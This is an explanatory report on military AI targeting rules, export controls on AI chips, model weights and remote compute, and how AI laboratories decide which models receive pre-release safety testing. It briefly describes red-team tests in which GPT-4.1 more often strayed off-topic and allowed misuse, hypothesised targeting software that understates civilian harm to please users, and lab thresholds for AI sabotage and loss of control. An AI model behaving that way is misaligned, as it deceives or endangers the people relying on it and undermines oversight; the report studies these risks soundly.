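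The public argument was largely about "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's definition of that term does not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to choose from. Anthropic could therefore have won the argument and Claude could still have helped plan every strike in Iran, as long as a person selected the targets. The military reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in Iran, though neither operation is known to have involved a fully autonomous weapon.

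A contract could instead be based on the task, for example by requiring the model to meet an agreed error rate before it may nominate human targets. But suppliers are now less able to insist on terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

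### Whether existing rules are enough

The Pentagon holds that the law already governs these tools through the people who use them. A commander who orders an attack must have good reason to believe that the target is military and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Rules of engagement add further limits. These requirements still apply when software suggests the target, and an officer cannot defend an unlawful strike by blaming the software's ranked list.

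This approach covers every tool, including those nobody has thought to classify, and doesn't tempt suppliers to redesign or rename their products. Horowitz, too, thinks people should be kept responsible and accountable, according to Nguyen and Horowitz. He told NOTUS that the 2023 directive was written to adapt to new technology, but he also thought it could be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

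The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That does not match the text, which sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which may come before the weapon is activated.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software influences the decision before it reaches the responsible person. They list several ways the software could go wrong. An enemy might corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. Training might lead it to favor targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. It might give low estimates of civilian harm because its users want them, or recommend actions that escalate a conflict. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they could plausibly occur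 in military systems.

They also worry that operators will trust recommendations too readily, especially under time pressure. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who can catch one another's mistakes, whereas it may be almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

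The objection seems strongest for errors that appear only across many cases. A careful officer may notice that one building looks like a school, but is unlikely to discover that the software underestimates civilian harm by a fifth in dense cities, because that requires comparing hundreds of estimates with what happened. Testers could look for this bias before a war, and holding the officer responsible afterwards would not replace that testing.

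That supports testing the software, but not necessarily treating it as a weapon. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that controls should not restrict it unnecessarily. He thought the hard part would be loosening the rules in time as the technology improved. If better software would spare civilians, delaying it for a slow review could cause harm as well as prevent it.

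Some of the necessary checks may be introduced without redefining "weapon". The June memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Congress had already provided for a Pentagon team to develop a framework for assessing AI models. If these methods become compulsory for software that proposes targets, its classification under Directive 3000.09 will matter less. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also name a person accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets and require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage.

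### The overdue update and the defence bill

Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, making the new directive due by 3 September. The memorandum instructs the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to review the directive every year after that. The updated directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether the directive should cover decision support, and its other instructions are mostly about adopting AI faster. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece the Washington Examiner published as the deadline approached, argued that the Pentagon had a chance to do more than improve its definitions.

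The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill was more specific. It would have the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. These uses include operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack, and "weaponeering" (choosing the right weapon and how to use it), so the guidelines would cover most of what Maven does. Clark called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

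The Senate committee's version, finished on 10 June, would put the existing review of autonomous weapons into law. It would also require systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and would create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but does not explain what that judgment would involve. The independent test office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

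Congress had apparently not settled the final text by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging it to include such limits. The House wording would close much of the gap between software inside a weapon and the same software outside it. But it calls for guidelines and lets the Pentagon decide whether they include a legal review or independent tests. It also applies to systems "intended" to influence decisions about force, so a general-purpose assistant that an intelligence officer started using to rank targets might not be covered until somebody acknowledged that use.

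## How do export controls classify AI?

Targeting software that does not undergo weapons review at home may still need an export licence. Governments list the items whose export they restrict, and officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use before granting a licence. If a product matches no entry on the list, the exporter can usually ship it without a licence.

AI fits these lists badly because officials wrote them mainly for things that cross borders, but a customer abroad can use a chip or a model remotely.

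### How an exporter finds the right entry

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, which mostly covers civilian goods that also have military uses. Each entry has a five-character code. The first digit gives the field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (A is equipment, D is software, E is technology). The main codes for AI chips are 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them (Compute Law Blog, 2026).

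Many entries on the control list use technical parameters, such as speed or range. Others depend on design intent and cover an item only if it was "specially designed" for a certain function. The bureau also has end-use rules, which can require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for, say, a missile programme.

Once the exporter has found the entry, it looks up the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. A chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason, and the exporter then checks whether an exception applies. Items that the regulations cover but no entry describes fall into a category called EAR99, and most of them need no licence for most destinations.

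Exporters normally classify their own products, as providers do under the AI Act, though they can ask the bureau for a ruling. An entry based on a number leaves them less room for interpretation.

### Chips for data centres and chips for games

The US began controlling exports of AI chips in October 2022 to keep China and other countries of concern from using them in ways that threaten national security. The original control-list entry classified chips by both their processing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with the same processing speed but slower connections. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with two new paragraphs, .a and .b.

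The new entry relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip could theoretically perform per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually take the speed from the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

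A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some less powerful chips. The bureau added the density threshold because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

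A note to the entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This wording can separate products that use the same chip design, such as Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a card for computer games. Their shared design has an area of about 294 square millimetres.

According to Nvidia's specifications, the L4 performs about 242 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 121 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 121 × 8, or about 1,940, and its density is 6.6. The gaming card performs about 320 trillion operations, which gives a TPP of 2 × 160 × 8, or 2,560, and a density of 8.7. The gaming card scores higher on both measures, but the entry covers only the L4.

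| Nvidia product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Position under 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Data centres | 15,830 | 19.4 | Covered |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | Covered |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Games | 2,560 | 8.7 | Not covered, because of its design and marketing |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,280 | 8.7 | Covered, because its TPP is above 4,800 |

If Nvidia advertised the RTX 4070 Ti for data centres, the same card would need a licence for export to China. The bureau added the note to avoid restricting ordinary consumer goods. Gaming cards also usually have less memory and poorer connections than data-centre cards, so they are less suitable for training a large model. But Nvidia controls only how it markets a card, and a buyer can still install a thousand of them in a warehouse.

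The TPP ceiling of 4,800 limits how much a chip's marketing can affect its classification. The RTX 4090 exceeded the ceiling, and Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. A numerical threshold is hard to dispute, but a company can still design a product to fall just below it.

The government can also change the licence rule without changing the entry. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of certain commercially available chips, and now considers them case by case if the exporter meets its conditions. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives the H200 as an example, which is still in the same category as before, although a sale is no longer likely to be refused because of it. The bureau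 cites the national security benefits of US leadership in AI as its reason for the change.

### When the chipmaker has to assume the worst

Nvidia knows what its chips are for, but a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may know only what the customer tells it. In 2024, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, a company under US restrictions. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

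A January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a and were designed or marketed for data centres. The designer's own description is not enough to rebut this presumption. A foundry can avoid it if the US government has approved or authorised the designer, or if other evidence, such as a low enough transistor count, shows that the chip is less powerful.

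The bureau tightened this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that designers without approval now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The burden falls partly on honest designers of phone or car chips, who have to prove that their products are what they claim. But they hold the evidence, and a foundry that accepted their word without it would be in the same position TSMC was in.

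### Software that learns to read satellite images

In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 0D521 to its export controls. The entry covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a kind of model long used to recognise images) to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. Geospatial imagery includes satellite and aerial photographs, and a point cloud is a three-dimensional map made of measured points. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

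The entry is in a series for items that give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* reproduces the full definition, under which the software must do all of the following:

- let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on a screen, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
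- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the examples to make them more alike;
- train the network to detect the object from those examples; and
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that already recognises forty types of military vehicle may be more useful in a war than one an analyst must first train, but it falls outside the entry if it cannot train a network. A program that trains a transformer, a newer type of network, would not strictly fit either. Nor would a general model that can find vehicles in satellite images and do many other tasks, because nobody specially designed it for this one.

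The law firm WSGR calls the control "narrowly tailored". It is narrow because companies use similar software to survey crops and map roads, and a definition based on "finding objects in images" would cover much of the industry. But officials described one product in such detail that changing the software's method was enough to avoid the control.

The entry was also temporary. The bureau planned to propose the software for control by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export lists, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020). Until then it had to keep renewing the American control, which it did in 2021 and 2022. The June 2026 text on CustomsMobile still includes the definition, but with an expiry date of 6 January 2023. Unless the bureau moved it to another entry, the software has since been EAR99, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls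 on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) describes as the lowest level of control. An exporter who read only the definition could easily think the control still applied.

### The short life of the model-weights entry

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It also created an export control entry for model weights, 4E091.

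The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this entry to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models with both civilian and military uses whose developers had not published the weights. The entry covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The bureau said it aimed to protect US national security and foreign policy interests as the most advanced models spread. Published weights were not controlled, because US export law generally does not cover published information.

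The entry also gave the government a way to restrict cloud computing. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. Renting out a chip was not an export, but a Chinese company that trained a large model on an American provider's chips would eventually want to export the weights to China.

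Companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule as a whole. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still in the federal code, although many people had taken the announcement for the rescission. The office also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. For a year and a half, then, the entry covering very large closed models still applied on paper, but the administration had promised not to enforce it.

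The bureau formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. In an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) lists the other provisions removed with it, including the definition of "model weights" and the special rule on weights produced abroad. Gayed welcomes the change, arguing that trying to police weights was overreach and pushed allied governments towards suppliers outside the US.

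No equivalent entry has replaced it. Closed weights are now presumably EAR99 unless another entry or an end-use rule covers them, so a chip may need a licence for a destination where the model trained on it does not. One argument for controlling chips more strictly is that officials can count them and each can do only one company's work at a time, whereas weights fit on a few drives. But that also makes weights harder to get back once somebody has copied them, which is a reason to control them more.

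### Renting a chip instead of buying one

Exporting means sending something out of the country or, in some cases, releasing technology to a foreigner. A company that rents a chip by the hour receives only the results of its calculations. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in a third country even if it could not have bought them without a licence.

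The bureau took a similar view of software. According to the law firm Wiley, a company was not exporting a program if it ran the program on an American server and let foreigners use it there, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Using a chatbot over the internet fits that description, because the user gets the model's answers while the model stays on the server.

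The distinction is reasonable for a model, because a provider can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but can do neither once they have a copy. It is less convincing for chips, because a customer who rents a thousand of them can train a model and keep the weights after the contract ends.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also ended the Diffusion Rule, partly closes this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers must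 obtain a licence within 90 days.

The bureau did this by treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer that requires a licence. The licence still applies to the chip, and the bureau did not declare that renting out a chip counts as exporting it. An American data centre may therefore be outside the rule, because a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, wherever the customer is.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips involved. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,830, so about 760 of them would exceed the threshold. Data centres that share their workload as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between two connected buildings.

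Almost all of these are facts that an official could check: the type of chip, the number of chips and the location of the customer's headquarters. The exception is what the chips are used for. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for users of social media. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same national security threat, which is plausible, and the exemption lets foreign data centres keep some large customers. But the same chips can train a language model. If a Chinese retailer rented 2,000 H200s for recommendations and used half of them for something else, the invoice would be the same, so the data centre would have to look at the workload to find out.

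According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years.

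Morrison Foerster is more critical and calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau.

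### China's draft list

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that lists which technologies companies may not export and which they may export with permission. On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft covers the overseas deployment of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces (which let a customer's software send requests to a model), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

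ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that the draft also excludes websites and mobile apps, even if the model behind them contains controlled technology. A Chinese company could therefore answer questions from users in Brazil with a restricted model running in Shanghai, but would need permission to install that model on a server in São Paulo, even though the users might not notice any difference.

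This is close to the American position on online access to a model, but the two countries differ over the model itself. China would restrict transfers of the model, while the United States has just removed its only export-control entry for model weights. For chips, the United States has started to disregard the distinction between goods and services because it is worried about Chinese companies' access to computing power. The Chinese draft keeps the distinction, which suits a government that wants foreigners to use its companies' products without being able to reverse-engineer them.

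Some of the proposed bans depend on facts that a buyer could not find by inspecting the product. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. An agent built for a ministry could be banned while a nearly identical one built for a supermarket is not. The exporter knows whom it built the agent for, but a foreign customer or customs officer would have to rely on the exporter's word.

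Chinese officials describe the revision as routine management of the technology trade, not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Analysts quoted in Global Times say China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to keep core technology from leaving. The main worry abroad is that the rules could slow Chinese AI companies just as developers elsewhere are adopting their cheaper models. By 22 October, two of those companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, which suggests the government wants to supervise such exports more than stop them.

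### A drone that counts as an aircraft

With large drones, the government itself changed the label. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among 35 countries, dating from 1987, to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to start from a strong presumption against exporting them.

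The American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone that carries missiles and cameras, is well over both limits. In 2020, the first Trump administration decided to treat slower drones of this kind as if they belonged in the regime's less strict category. In September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review exports of large drones as it reviews those of crewed military aircraft, not missiles. Officials no longer start from a presumption of refusal, though they can still refuse a sale and still notify Congress of major ones.

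Supporters of the change argue that the regime was designed for missiles. They say a Reaper drone has more in common with a fighter aircraft than with a missile, because it takes off from a runway and returns to fly again, and the regime does not restrict fighter aircraft in this way. They also point out that China, which is not a member, has sold armed drones to countries that the United States turned away.

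However, the regime has no court to settle what its categories mean, so it works only as long as its members read them in much the same way. Russia is also a member and could reinterpret the categories for its own exports. Nor did the announcement change the Reaper's range or payload. If 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres are the wrong limits for drones, the members could agree on new ones, though all 35 would have to consent.

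Neither limit has anything to do with AI. A drone that chooses its own targets, and so might need senior review at the Pentagon, is in the same category as one that a pilot flies from the ground, if both can carry the same load the same distance. The comparison with aircraft is weakest for large drones that carry an explosive charge and crash into the target, because they don't come back, even though they may fly like an aircraft for hours.

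## Which models do AI laboratories evaluate before release?

The company that trains an AI model largely decides whether anyone tests it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that explains when the company will test a model and what it will do if the results are worrying. Laws in California and the EU now require some of this work, but the companies still decide whether a model is new enough or capable enough to need the full set of tests.

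Outsiders usually learn about the tests from a system card, the report in which a laboratory publishes its safety evaluations (Google calls it a model card). If a model comes out without one, outsiders can't tell on release day whether the company ran no tests, ran a shorter set than usual, or ran all of them and didn't publish the results.

### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that the company's existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

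- every frontier model it plans to release;
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it;
- an existing model offered under significantly different conditions, such as with downloadable weights; and
- an update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI does not define "frontier model" but gives o1 and o3 as examples. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

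The rule is partly circular. OpenAI tests a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, but before testing it has to judge whether the model might have reached one. This judgment is easy for a model much weaker than its predecessors and hardest for a model close to a threshold, where a mistake would matter most.

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

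OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and it could cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nuclear weapons are not on the main list of tracked capabilities, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified that OpenAI cannot fully study the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would address it through usage rules and monitoring.

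A year later, OpenAI partly restored persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, lists this as a systemic risk. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. But OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand, so a capability can be listed without being tested before release. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

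Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and for AI that can automate research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

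The table compares the three companies' rules. The Anthropic column follows the policy as amended in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | All public models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks | New frontier models |
| Capabilities tracked | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control |
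| When an update counts as new | Its capabilities rise unexpectedly, or the conditions of use change significantly | It is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly | It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| What sets the deadline | Deployment, or development if the model may be Critical | The calendar, with extra reports for some public releases and internal models | First external release, and large-scale internal use for some AI research capabilities |

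All three companies use words such as "significant" or "material" to decide when an update needs another review, and none of the rules in that row sets a numerical threshold.

### Anthropic's changes of February 2026

Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for assessing its models. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one it had assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The interval had previously been three months, and Anthropic (2026) records that the company once finished its evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. The delay could be measured because the rule set a deadline, which a standard such as "significantly more capable" does not.

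The older policy also tied the results to a decision about whether to continue development and deployment. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing both if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

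On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that unconditional commitment. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It would still delay a model that can automate AI research if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

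Anthropic's argument may justify dropping the promise to pause, but it is a weaker argument for doing less testing, because testing a model does not give competitors the lead that a pause would. But the new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones, with evaluations of each model and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

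Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. If a new public model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. Under the February version, Anthropic compared the new model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under the July version, it compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card.

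This lets the baseline rise with each release. Suppose Anthropic released three updates, each with twice the effective compute of the model before it and a system card that covered the relevant risks. The old rule would have required a comprehensive assessment at the second update, which would have four times the original model's effective compute. Under the new rule, Anthropic could decide that none of the three was significantly more capable than the model before it, even though the third would have eight times the original's effective compute. The next Risk Report would still cover them, but the latest model might have been in use for months by then.

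### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". In the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI reasoned that it had no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4.5 did worse than two of these models, o1 and o3-mini, on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" sentence from the card soon after publishing it.

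OpenAI evaluated GPT-4.5 despite its label, running automated tests throughout training and again on the final model. The model had twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested it, though METR had only seven days with an earlier version. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model "medium" risk overall, and OpenAI published the results on the day of release.

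On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. The earlier GPT-4.5 had the same label but got a full system card, so the label alone cannot explain why GPT-4.1 had none.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems on a standard software engineering test, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, the model many businesses were using. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. They are voluntary, but OpenAI had publicly described them as part of how it holds itself accountable.

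When CyberScoop asked about the decision for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the "plausible chance" rule in the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI dated 15 April, the day after the model's release. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that standard, a model can be more capable than anything that existed in 2023 and still not qualify, because the frontier has advanced since then. The standard is sensible for finding new dangers, but less useful to a business that wants to know how its new model differs from the one it is replacing.

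SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, set up a financial advice chatbot with eleven security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. CyberScoop reports that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse when given the same instructions. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice, which suggests that the problem was partly a mismatch between GPT-4.1 and the original instructions. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in finding faults.

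None of this shows that GPT-4.1 should have been covered by the Preparedness Framework, since a chatbot that wanders off-topic is nowhere near helping to kill thousands of people. But OpenAI's system cards also report ordinary failures, such as harmful answers and invented facts, and a model can have more of these without being more powerful overall. OpenAI used the label "frontier" to decide whether to publish a card at all, so a test for catastrophic risk also determined whether customers were told about ordinary failures.

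Adler separately criticized OpenAI for not being clear about a change to the framework itself. OpenAI had previously committed to testing fine-tuned models, meaning models it had trained further for particular purposes, and the new version dropped this commitment. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

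On 14 May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and gave fuller reasons. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, so the safety considerations were different from those for a frontier model. He also wrote that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations. The public could not compare GPT-4.1 with o3 when OpenAI first released GPT-4.1, because o3 came out two days later.

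The same day, OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub, which showed results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The tests covered harmful content, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, invented facts, and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. They did not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had therefore evaluated GPT-4.1 at least partly, and published the results a month after the first customers got the model. It is not clear from what OpenAI published whether it also tested the model for the most dangerous capabilities.

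### The experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version, without a model card. Within days, people could use it for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

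A short model card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts told TechCrunch that it lacked important details. Google published a longer account later that month. The model left its preview stage in June.

If Doshi's account is right, Google had evaluated the model but not published the results. That is better than no testing, but users in March had to take Google's word that it had tested the model. A company can honestly call a model experimental, since it may still be changing the model and a card could soon be out of date. The label is a warning to expect faults, but it does not limit how many people can use the model or for what. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a preview and still published its card the day the model was released.

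In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Its September framework ties the risk assessment to a new model's first external release, presumably including an experimental one, but Google could assess the model by then and publish the results later.

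### Short reports for updates

When a laboratory regards a model as an update, it often publishes an addendum, a short report to be read with an earlier system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a typical example. It gives new results for harmful content, attempts to trick the models, and image inputs, and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards.

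The addendum covers dangerous capabilities in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High for biological and chemical risks, as it had treated GPT-5, and kept the same safeguards. It also tested near-final versions for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. OpenAI's coverage rule requires that judgment before testing, but here OpenAI based it on test results, which avoids the circularity. However, it did not publish the scores, so readers could not see how far below the threshold the models were.

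Carrying over a High rating is cautious because it keeps the safeguards in place, but a low rating is riskier to reuse, since the update may have gained a capability that the earlier model lacked. OpenAI says that when it fine-tunes or shrinks a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

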